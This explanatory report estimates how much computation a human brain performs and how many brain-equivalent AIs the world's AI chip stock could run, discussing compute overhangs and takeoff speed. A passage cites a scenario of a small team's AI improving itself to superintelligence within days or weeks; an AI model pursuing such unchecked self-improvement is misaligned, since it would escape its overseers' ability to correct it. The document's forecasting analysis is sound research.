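# How many human brains' worth of AI the world's chips could run, and whether a brain-efficient algorithm would cause a sudden takeoff

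## What does it mean to count computers in human brains?

Researchers who study the future of artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes measure the world's computers in human brains. They divide the estimated computing power of the world's AI chips by that of one brain. The result is an estimate of how many AIs as capable as a person could run on existing chips if someone found the right algorithm tomorrow. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ so widely that the result can be in the thousands or the billions. The number matters because a large one might mean that AI labor would multiply soon after the discovery, instead of growing over years as factories made more chips.

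### The units

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in something like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs each second. Carlsmith (2020) measures computing power in FLOP/s in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, a study for the funder Open Philanthropy. For scale, he notes that the supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, performs about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (a 4 followed by seventeen zeros). He adds that programs also need memory and quick access to it, so a machine with enough FLOP/s may still run a program badly.

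An AI chip, or accelerator, such as one of Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), is a processor built to do many simple calculations in parallel. The usual standard of comparison is Nvidia's H100. Nvidia's specification sheet lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, but that rate depends on sparsity, which lets the chip skip part of the arithmetic when a model's numbers contain zeros in a regular pattern. Nvidia explains in a longer account of the design that sparsity doubles the ordinary rate, so the ordinary peak is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Real programs reach only a fraction of a chip's peak, and engineers call that fraction the utilization.

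Most chips now on sale are not H100s. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the H100 brings in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue. To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* defines this unit by processing performance, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The research group Epoch AI compares chips by their peak speed on 8-bit numbers (*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*). That choice matters a little because an H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, and a chip without that doubling counts for less on Epoch's scale than it would on a 16-bit one. The compute stock is the total capacity of the AI chips that exist at a given time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts sales up to the end of 2025 at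 roughly 20 million H100e.

Training is the computation that produces a model, and running it (also called inference) is the computation that uses it. Training takes far more computation, since a system learns by running over and over. Carlsmith notes that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero trained on about 5 million games. In a comment on *Cruxes for overhang*, a post from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, a reader roughly estimates that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 probably needed about 10,000 GPUs to train and about 8 to run. A count in brains includes only the computation for running a trained AI, not for training it.

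### The assumption inside a brain-equivalent

A brain-equivalent is the hardware needed to run one human-level AI at human speed, if its algorithm needed no more computation than the brain. Such an algorithm would be brain-efficient, and engineers have not built any current AI system to meet that condition. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain at its tasks, "given the right software, which may be very hard to create". An H100 peaks at about that speed, so by his estimate one H100 is roughly one brain-equivalent, before correcting for memory or utilization.

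Carlsmith uses a bridge analogy to explain what such a figure can and cannot show. Someone who wants to build a bridge can count the bricks in an old brick bridge to learn how many are enough, though a cleverer builder might manage with fewer. If the old bridge is steel, it has no definite equivalent in bricks until the builder says what the new bridge has to do. Brains are like the steel bridge, since they work by electrical and chemical signals between cells and contain no arithmetic units. So Carlsmith asks only how many FLOP/s would be enough for the tasks a brain can do.

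Doing the brain's tasks may take much less compute than simulating the brain. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, compares two ways of multiplying two numbers on a laptop. The laptop can multiply them directly, or it can simulate, transistor by transistor, a pocket calculator multiplying them, which takes orders of magnitude longer. Byrnes expects the same of intelligence. Programmers who understood what the brain's cells compute could program a chip to do that computation directly, without simulating the cells.

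Byrnes describes two opposing views on whether AI will match the brain's efficiency. One camp expects AI to go far past it, because evolution barely selected brains for writing code or inventing technology. The other expects AI to lag for a long time, because programmers would have to reproduce the finely tuned machinery that evolved in the brain. Byrnes has little sympathy for either view, and guesses that dropping functions an AI could do without, such as smell, would reduce the computation by perhaps a factor of two. He treats the brain's computation as an upper bound on what a human-level AI requires. That bound applies to what is possible in principle, and the first human-level AI could still need vastly more because its makers may not have found the efficient program.

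The brain is also an awkward unit for measuring the computing that a single job needs. Byrnes quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who said in 2018 that a "brain" much smaller than an insect's is enough to play chess far better than a person. Byrnes's own rough check supports this. He thinks superhuman chess takes a network of fewer than 50 million adjustable numbers, while a honey bee has perhaps a billion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. An AI that did only part of what people do might therefore need much less than a brain-equivalent, and one that ran on a full brain-equivalent might still sit unused. Effective AI labor is a better measure of the work itself. It is the useful work that AI systems do, expressed as the number of human workers needed to do the same work.

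### Three things people call an overhang

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines a hardware overhang, also called a compute overhang, as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software. If owners then use that hardware for AI, many powerful systems will probably be running almost as soon as the first. If developers instead have the software before the hardware to run it becomes cheap, the first powerful AI will be very expensive and stay rare. With 20 million H100e in the world, there could be 20 million copies of an AI that needed one H100e, but only 20 copies of an AI that needed a million.

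Not everyone uses the term this way. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Taboo "compute overhang"*, asked friends what it meant, got different answers, and advised people to avoid the term or define it every time. People use it for at least three different situations.

AI Impacts' definition covers hardware that someone could divert to powerful AI once the algorithm existed, even if that hardware is already in use, as it is now. *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that in the spring of 2026 frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, said they worried they had spent too little on computing power. Epoch AI reported that the price of an hour on a GPU had risen about 30 percent that year. Yet Epoch AI also estimates that the five developers with the most computing power had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.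 Much of the rest probably served smaller developers and jobs such as choosing what appears in social media feeds. Anyone who wanted those chips for brain-efficient AIs would have to outbid or displace their current users.

"Overhang" can also mean that running a copy of a trained model takes far less computation than training it did. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024), by the pseudonymous writer devrandom, puts the gap for language models at several orders of magnitude. On the rough GPT-4 figures, the 10,000 GPUs that trained the model could afterwards run 1,250 copies of it. The commenter who gave those figures adds that the mismatch grows with size. A model three times as large takes nine times as much computation to train but only three times as much to run, so the cluster that trained it could run three times as many copies. *Counting AGIs* (cash and Taylor, 2024)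 opens with a forecast that by about 2027 the machines that train a model will be able to run millions of instances of it. A reply on the AI Impacts blog argues that a single training run could therefore take the world from nobody having some capability to everyone with the model's files running many copies. This could happen even with an algorithm much less efficient than the brain, provided that training the model takes much more hardware than running it.

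The remaining usage comes from debates about regulation. If a government capped the size of training runs while factories kept making chips, and later lifted the cap, labs could jump to a much larger run than any before. Labs in this case would already have algorithms worth scaling up and would lack only permission. AI Impacts argues that such a pause leads to rapid progress later only if labs can largely catch up to where they would have been, and either the cap ends suddenly or labs evade it. Labs seem unlikely to catch up fully. A lab would do better at a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP (a total, not a rate) if it had done one of 10²⁷ FLOP a year earlier, and a paused lab also misses out on some of the revenue and AI research tools that would have sped up its work. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that one way to enforce a temporary pause is to make companies spend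 all their compute on inference. The chips would be fully occupied under such a rule, but the capacity for a future training run would still grow.

A count in brain-equivalents measures the hardware that could be diverted, and Stein-Perlman objects to that use. His friends most often defined an overhang as already having enough hardware for human-level AI, which he thinks is not a useful concept. He argues that with arbitrarily good methods, very little hardware would be enough, so a claim about hardware means nothing until one says how good the algorithms are. He adds that forecasts should look at how much hardware a lab could use, regardless of the global supply. The logic is sound, but the brain-equivalent partly meets the objection, because it fixes the algorithm's efficiency at a level that at least one physical system has reached. It doesn't measure the chance that anyone will find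 such an algorithm. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post centers the concept on that chance, saying that the world may be one or a few easy-to-find insights away from building human-level AI with far less computation than today's largest training runs use.

### Where the comparison came from

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1976) found that computers were about a million times less powerful than intelligent nervous systems, and he blamed the gap for AI's disappointing progress. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated that a program matching the retina would need 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated 100 million MIPS for the whole brain. He expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recounts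 an earlier estimate that scaled by the number of neurons instead of size and was ten times lower.

John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, had doubts from the start. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough. He also thought that the AI ideas of the time might fail even with a billion times the processing power. If he was right about the computers, the world had something close to a hardware overhang in 1976, and it lasted for decades without any sudden change.

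### A count and a claim about speed

The word "overhang" entered the discussion in an argument about how quickly AI would advance. Foresight Institute's *Early retirement — how soon?* asked whether AI would come slowly, as processing power allowed, or whether its "secret sauce" would be found when brain-scale hardware was already cheap. In *Why early singularities are softer*, which describes a talk he gave with Carl Shulman, Sandberg (2010) argued that a late software breakthrough would bring the sharper change. Both works concern takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. A takeoff is called fast if it lasts weeks or months and slow if it lasts years or decades.

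We need to find out both how many brain-equivalents the existing chips could run and how quickly a brain-efficient algorithm would change the amount of AI labor. The first answer doesn't determine the second. For example, *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a scenario that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky advocated, the "brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team's system improves itself from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. The system uses very little hardware, so the number of brain-equivalents the world's chips could run hardly affects how fast this takeoff is.

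A large count can also go with slow change. *Computing Overhang*, an entry in the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong, cites a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000. Spread evenly over those fifteen years, the gain from algorithms is about a doubling each year. Someone in 1988 who calculated what that year's computers could do with the algorithms of 2003 would have gotten an enormous number, but could not have known from it whether the gain would take one night or fifteen years.

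## How much computation does a human brain perform?

A brain has no arithmetic units, so any FLOP/s figure for it requires converting its activity into arithmetic operations. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) explains that this is hard because neurons are noisy, and what a neuron does can depend on the exact timing of the signals it receives and on the chemicals around it. A researcher could count one FLOP each time a neuron might fire, one each time a connection between neurons might carry a signal, or all the arithmetic in a simulation of the cell. An average neuron has at least a thousand connections, so counting connections instead of neurons raises the estimate at least a thousandfold. No measurement would settle which count is right, and *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) says the question "has no canonical answer".

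*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform the brain's tasks. Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts and calls his numbers back-of-the-envelope calculations. He defines a task as turning certain inputs into certain outputs, such as reading a paper submitted to *Nature* and writing, within a week, a review as good as an average reviewer's. The machine doesn't have to be conscious, but it must have enough FLOP/s to learn new tasks as people do.

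Neuroscientists can't yet give a firm answer. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, but in 2020 they still had no simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues describe newer models that reproduce specific behaviors of the worm, but they add that nobody knows which biological details a faithful copy of a brain must include. Better data might not be enough. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor, in which they could observe and change anything. They found interesting structure but no meaningful account of how the chip organizes its processing.

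Experts' answers therefore depend heavily on what they assume by default. According to Carlsmith, some assume that a simple model of a neuron is enough, while others assume that all the biological complexity matters. He estimated the brain's computation in four ways and put the most weight on the one that counts signals between cells.

### Counting signals between cells

A neuron receives signals mostly on branches called dendrites. If the voltage across its membrane reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending an electrical pulse called a spike down a long fiber to its synapses, where it meets other cells. There the spike can trigger the release of chemicals that raise or lower the receiving cell's voltage. Neuroscientists call the expected size of this effect the synapse's weight.

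Carlsmith's "mechanistic" method adds up the arithmetic it would take to model these signals. He reasons that a process inside a cell can affect what the brain achieves only if it changes the signals that the cell sends to others. A model that reproduces those signals can leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry. For the synapses, the calculation is

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spike per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

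The number of synapses is based on roughly 10¹¹ neurons with an average of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. The firing rate is lower than the 10 or even 100 spikes per second used in many older estimates. Carlsmith prefers a low rate mainly because spikes use energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and that 13 per second would use more than the whole body. Lennie's estimate for the cortex, the brain's outer layer, was 0.16 spikes per second. Electrode recordings often show higher rates, but they may miss many neurons that rarely fire. If the true average were 10 spikes per second, the top of the range would rise tenfold.

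The low figure of 1 FLOP per spike covers a single addition of the synapse's weight to the receiving cell's voltage. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough for this, and he cites a study that found a synapse holds at least 4.7 bits of information. The high figure of 100 leaves room for complications, such as the way a spike's effect builds up and fades over some milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP for modeling that.

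This calculation uses Carlsmith's assumption that a synapse requires no computation while no spike arrives. That is reasonable for an efficient program, but most existing simulations don't run that way. A program that updated every synapse each millisecond would make 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, and each update might take several FLOP. Zanichelli and colleagues report that updating synapses only when spikes arrive lowers the computation by a couple of orders of magnitude or more. The reduction is smaller in dense networks that fire a lot, and few of the programs that neuroscientists run on GPUs support the technique.

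The neurons themselves need a separate allowance, because a model also has to work out when each one fires. Synapses outnumber neurons at least a thousandfold, so this might seem negligible. But a model may have to recalculate a neuron's state a thousand or more times per second, and a synapse only when a spike arrives, which roughly cancels the difference. The cost depends on how detailed the model is:

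| Model of a neuron | Arithmetic per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 FLOP every 10 milliseconds | about 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich model, a simplified spiking neuron | 13 FLOP every millisecond | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the currents through the membrane | 120 FLOP every 0.1 milliseconds | about 10¹⁷ |
| Deep neural network that imitates a detailed cortical cell | 10 million FLOP every millisecond | about 10²¹ |

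Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, enough for anything from the simple unit to the Hodgkin-Huxley model. For the whole brain, this comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the same range as for the synapses. He suspects that a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron is unnecessary, since simpler models have predicted the spikes of real neurons fairly well in some experiments. But many of those experiments used cells in a dish or in the retina, so their results may not generalize well to the rest of a living brain.

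Dendrites are the largest uncertainty in this part of the estimate, because they can combine signals in complicated ways before the signals reach the cell body. Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that their tree shape limits how much computation they add. Suppose a simple model of a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies one operation that takes 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010 FLOP. If the neuron instead has ten branches that each do this with 100 inputs, and the cell body does the same with the ten results, the total is 1,120 FLOP. A tree can't have more branching points than inputs, so the total can rise at most about elevenfold. But this argument compares models that process every input at every time step. If a program saves work by handling synapses only when spikes arrive, but still has to recalculate hundreds of branches every millisecond, the branches could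 account for most of the computation.

Carlsmith thinks learning probably fits within the same 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, partly because many of the processes involved are slower than spikes, but he considers learning a significant uncertainty. He also doubts that the brain's other signals add much. These include chemicals that spread widely between cells and signals from glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. They are slower than spikes, less precisely targeted, rarer, or less clearly relevant to what the brain accomplishes.

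### Estimates from vision, energy and communication

The "functional" method takes the computation a computer uses to do the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. The classic example is Moravec's estimate from the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain. Grace (2015), in a survey of brain estimates for AI Impacts, converts this to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Moravec assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, but it can also anticipate movement, adapt to different lighting and signal that something expected has failed to appear. The scaling factor is also uncertain, because the brain is anywhere from a thousand to a million times the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. In his research summary for Open Philanthropy, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith applies these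 factors to Moravec's figure for the retina and gets 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the brain. Using deep neural networks that predict the retina's output more accurately raises the range to 10¹⁶–10²⁰ FLOP/s, but these networks may use far more arithmetic than the retina's job requires.

Carlsmith makes a similar estimate from the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. An efficient image classifier needs about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, and people recognize about ten pictures per second, so matching that rate takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. He then guesses what share of the visual cortex does comparable work and how much more computation a classifier would need to be as good as a person. He calls these numbers "very made-up". In his highest estimate, classification uses only 1% of the primary visual cortex, and matching people takes 1,000 times more computation than the classifier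 uses. That puts the whole brain at 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Because even these cautious guesses put the brain near the top of the mechanistic range, he takes them as weak evidence that the range isn't much too low.

Carlsmith's "limit" method relies on Landauer's principle, which sets the least energy a computer must spend to erase one bit of information. Ordinary arithmetic on a chip erases bits, so an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, or about 10²¹ with 8-bit numbers. Matching the brain could still require more, because in theory a system can do complicated computations while erasing very few bits. But the brain probably operates far from the limit. Byrnes's essay *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* gives the example of a spike traveling down a nerve fiber. The cell spends energy along the entire length of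 the fiber but only moves one bit from one place to another. Various experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that the true requirement is well below the limit, and he agrees that it is unlikely to be higher.

The "communication" method compares how fast brains and computers move information around, assuming that well-designed systems balance computation and communication. Carlsmith reports two estimates that he didn't check, and they disagree. Paul Christiano judged that the brain's capacity to communicate is no better than that of an Nvidia V100, a GPU from 2017, which suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. AI Impacts treated each spike that crosses a synapse as one step through a network and counted 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ steps per second. Eight leading supercomputers had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s of computing capacity for each such step per second. At the same ratio, the brain would perform 10¹⁶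 to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. In *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), AI Impacts warns that this range doesn't include uncertainty about the method itself. That uncertainty is large, since evolution had no reason to give brains the same balance as supercomputers.

Carlsmith draws on all four methods to judge that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough, and he gives less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹. He finds the reasons to go below the mechanistic range stronger than those to go above it. For example, neurons are noisy and redundant, so modeling each one may be unnecessary. He also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned toward low numbers.

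### The case for 10¹⁴ or less

Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's calculation and lowers each factor. He uses 10¹⁴ synapses instead of 10¹⁵, because he traces the higher number to an unexplained figure in a talk and to a calculation that gave every neuron as many synapses as the large cells of the cortex have. He also thinks 0.1 spikes per second is a better guess than 1. Together, these figures give 10¹³ spikes arriving at synapses each second, but he allows for up to 10¹⁴. He assumes 1 FLOP for each arriving spike, citing one proposal that dendrites do little more than simple logical operations such as AND and OR. His total is therefore 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

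Byrnes's last step relies on the difference between running an algorithm and simulating the tissue that runs it. Besides the pocket calculator, he uses the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 game console that ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer struggled to make a perfectly faithful imitation run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, which had a thousand times the console's clock speed. In the 1990s, less faithful programs ran the same games well enough on 25-megahertz PCs. By analogy, Byrnes thinks that programming the brain's learning algorithms directly could reduce the computation needed by a factor of perhaps 100, though he admits that he gives no justification for that number.

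Byrnes doesn't strictly need it, because 10¹⁴ FLOP/s was already the top of his range before he applied it. But his sum doesn't separately count the computation needed to work out when neurons fire, which would take 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with the Izhikevich model. His figure would be ten times too low if a machine had to run something like that model for every neuron, but it could be too high if the machine only had to do what the neurons accomplish together. So the disagreement with Carlsmith's central figure is mostly about how much of the neurons' behavior is part of the algorithm and how much is just the way biology runs it.

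Byrnes also makes a rough comparison with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He estimates that one pass through the model, plus the backward pass used for learning, takes about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP. If a tenth of the cortex does comparable work with language and concepts, and a thought takes 0.3 seconds, then a cortex running at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would use 3 × 10¹² FLOP on that work per thought, ten times as much as GPT-3. The comparison doesn't suggest that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is too low, although nobody knows whether a pass through a language model is comparable to a thought.

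The figure matters to Byrnes because Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, performs about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. In 2023 he gave a 75% chance that one such PC could run a human-level AI at human speed. By human-level he means able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, and he assumes that developers have spent a few years making the algorithm more efficient. In 2024 he raised his estimate of how much information a brain stores but kept the 75%. If he is wrong, he thinks the most likely reason is that researchers will miss an important principle the brain uses to save computation and make up for it with much more hardware. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and computing hardware, objected that a GPU would need about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s to do the brain's 10¹⁴ operations, because the brain's connections are sparse and GPUs reach their top speed only on dense blocks of arithmetic.

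Yudkowsky has suggested that a human-equivalent mind could run on far less computing power. He is talking about the best possible program, which might work nothing like a brain, so his claims aren't estimates of what the brain computes. In a discussion that Byrnes quotes, he said that a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if human programmers, given a hundred or a thousand years, got close to doing it on a home computer from 1995. Byrnes found no written argument for either claim. One critic objected that seeing in real time takes at least a few operations for every pixel of every video frame, which is more than a 286 can do. Byrnes adds that the chip can address only 16 megabytes of memory, probably too little to hold what a person knows. These objections are fairly strong against the 286 but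 don't rule out the 1995 computer.

### The case for a higher figure

When Byrnes wrote, 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus had predicted how much computation a human-level AI would use five years after someone first demonstrated one. Their median was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 3,000 times his upper bound. Byrnes suspects that many of them imagined a larger version of existing language models, with no important new algorithms. He also notes that the question defined "human-level" much less strictly than he does. The forecast is about the machines people will build, which could be much less efficient than the brain, so it is weak evidence of how much computation the brain performs.

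Grace lists estimates from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Moravec's is the lowest, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil's is about 10¹⁶. The three highest come from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who estimated in 2008 how much computation it would take to emulate a brain by copying its internal workings in software. They got 10¹⁸ for a network of spiking neurons, 10²² for a more detailed model of the cells' electrical activity and 10²⁵ for a model that includes the chemistry of metabolism. At 2015 prices, running a brain for an hour would have cost $3 by Moravec's figure and $1 trillion by the highest one. Much of this spread arises because Moravec wanted to match what the brain does, while Sandberg and Bostrom wanted to reproduce how it does it, which can take far more computation.

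The best argument that matching the brain's abilities also takes a huge amount of computation comes from research on single neurons. David Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial neural networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. As Carlsmith recounts, they needed a seven-layer network, which uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. With 10¹¹ neurons, that comes to about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for the brain. When the researchers removed the effects of NMDA receptors from the model neuron, a much smaller network with one hidden layer was enough. According to *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025), this type of receptor responds strongly only when a chemical signal arrives while the dendrite's voltage is already raised, so a branch of the neuron can detect whether inputs arrive together and in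 what order. Some dendrites can even respond to either of two inputs but not to both at once, which a simple artificial neuron can't do.

The experiment shows that a real neuron may be complicated, but not that the brain needs all that complexity. Beniaguev and colleagues say a smaller network might do the job. They also required very precise predictions of both the voltage and the timing of every spike, and nobody knows whether thinking depends on either at that precision. Carlsmith adds that a neuron may not be able to do everything that a network predicting it can do, just as a hurricane can't do everything that a supercomputer predicting it can. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this directly by teaching a living neuron a task that their network could learn, such as recognizing handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high figures, but Christiano was very skeptical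 that the test would work.

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) estimates that the human brain performs between 8.6 × 10¹⁶ and 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, but it assumes that neurons fire at their maximum possible rate of 1,000 to 2,000 times per second. With an average of one spike per second per neuron, the same calculation gives roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

### Recent evidence and the figures to use

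Recent neuroscience has strengthened, but not settled, the case for simple models of neurons. In *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, Lynn (2025) tested whether neurons respond to each input separately or to particular combinations of inputs. In several brain regions and species, models that treated each input separately explained most of the variation in neurons' activity. These models are mathematically the same as a common type of artificial neuron. This favors lower estimates of the computation per neuron and is evidence against the idea that each neuron needs a seven-layer network. The unexplained variation could still matter, however. Carlsmith compares this to speech, where someone could predict a lot about a conversation, such as its common sounds and who speaks when, and still be unable to produce a meaningful sentence.

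Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements for emulating a brain "radically uncertain". They worked out two scenarios, one with very simple spiking neurons and one that divides each neuron into five parts and uses Hodgkin-Huxley equations. If the simulation updated everything at each time step, emulating a human brain would take a cluster on the scale of xAI's Colossus, whose 100,000 H100s have a theoretical peak of about 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Processing synapses only when spikes arrive would cut the computation by several orders of magnitude. Neither scenario includes the long-term changes that form new memories. But both are meant to copy the brain's workings, which an AI wouldn't need to do if it only had to match the brain's abilities.

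Researchers who need a single number still mostly start from Carlsmith's. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* uses his 10¹⁵ FLOP/s directly. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from the same figure but raises it by one to two orders of magnitude, on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient and AI may not be. The result is about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, give or take a factor of 100. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses 10¹⁶, with a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷. These figures add little independent evidence about the brain.

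Four values are worth using in the division. The best central figure is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, because it is Carlsmith's judgment after the broadest review and nothing published since gives a strong reason to change it. Byrnes's 10¹⁴ is a plausible low value if an AI can do what neurons accomplish without modeling each one. A plausible high value is 10¹⁷, the top of the mechanistic range and close to the upper end of the AI Impacts estimate. The last value, 10²¹, would be about right if every neuron needed its own deep network. It is included because Carlsmith could not rule out even higher requirements, though he gives them less than a 10% chance.

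## How much AI hardware exists, and who uses it?

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that vendors had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Sales have grown quickly since then, and extrapolating from that growth gives a stock of nearly 50 million H100 equivalents in early December 2026. At 16-bit precision, those totals come to about 2 × 10²² and 5 × 10²² FLOP/s.

### How Epoch AI counts the chips

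Chip companies rarely publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI mostly estimates the number from financial data. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI takes Nvidia's quarterly revenue from AI computing, splits it among chip models with the help of Nvidia's comments to investors, and divides each part by an estimated average price. For 2024, it assumes that an H100 or an H200 (a version with more memory) sold for $25,000 to $32,000. The quarterly table in Epoch AI's *AI chip production* gives an estimate of about 790,000 of these chips for the third quarter of that year, with a 90% interval of roughly 680,000 to 930,000.

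Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next one, Blackwell, not counting China. Epoch AI estimates 4.3 million and 2.5 million. A Blackwell chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so if Huang's numbers are exact, Epoch AI's total for the whole industry was about 5% too low at the time.

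Other companies' chips are harder to count. Google doesn't say how many TPUs it has, so Epoch AI estimates what Google pays Broadcom, which arranges their manufacture, and divides that by an estimated price per chip based on production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon's Trainium chips, it relies mainly on a sales figure that Amazon released, and for Huawei's chips it has only outside analysts' estimates. Epoch AI sometimes has to correct its estimates by a lot. In January 2026, according to its *Changelog*, it raised its estimate of the computing capacity of Google's TPUs by 36%, mostly because it now thought Google had switched to newer models sooner. In March it cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. This removed only about 700,000 H100e, or 4% of the world total, because Trainium2 is slower than an H100.

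Epoch AI bases its H100e figures on 8-bit speed because developers now widely use 8-bit numbers to run models and, at the major labs, to train them. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. The H20, a version of the H100 that Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market, counts as 0.15. Most of the 90% intervals for individual estimates extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central figure.

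In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated the total at more than 15 million H100e. The rise to 20 million by May probably reflects only one more quarter of sales, since Epoch AI now estimates that the total was about 16 million at the end of September 2025.

### Converting the stock into FLOP/s

The total in FLOP/s depends on how many bits each number uses. Epoch AI notes that most AI chips, like the H100, are about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. At the H100's 16-bit peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 could perform 2 × 10²² FLOP/s. At 8 bits, they could perform 4 × 10²².

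Whether to use the 8-bit or 16-bit total for counting brains depends on how precise the arithmetic has to be. Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit numbers would be enough for modeling synapses, which would justify the larger, 8-bit total. But a brain-efficient algorithm might need more precision in some steps, so the 16-bit total is safer. AI 2027 also uses 16-bit speeds. The choice changes the final count by a factor of two, which is small compared with the uncertainty about how much computation the brain does.

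### How fast the stock is growing

Epoch AI's most widely quoted estimate, from *AI chip production*, is that total capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1, or a doubling every six to eight months. The starting point may inflate this rate, because Epoch AI counts no chips from before 2022, so its total begins near zero and rises steeply at first. Epoch AI's earlier *NVIDIA chip production*, which covered only Nvidia's chips but went back to 2019, found growth by a factor of 2.3 a year.

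*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Josh You, tracks the capacity that vendors sell each quarter rather than the total sold so far. These sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold growth in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI says they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Nvidia had not yet recorded any Rubin revenue as of the quarter that ended in July 2026.

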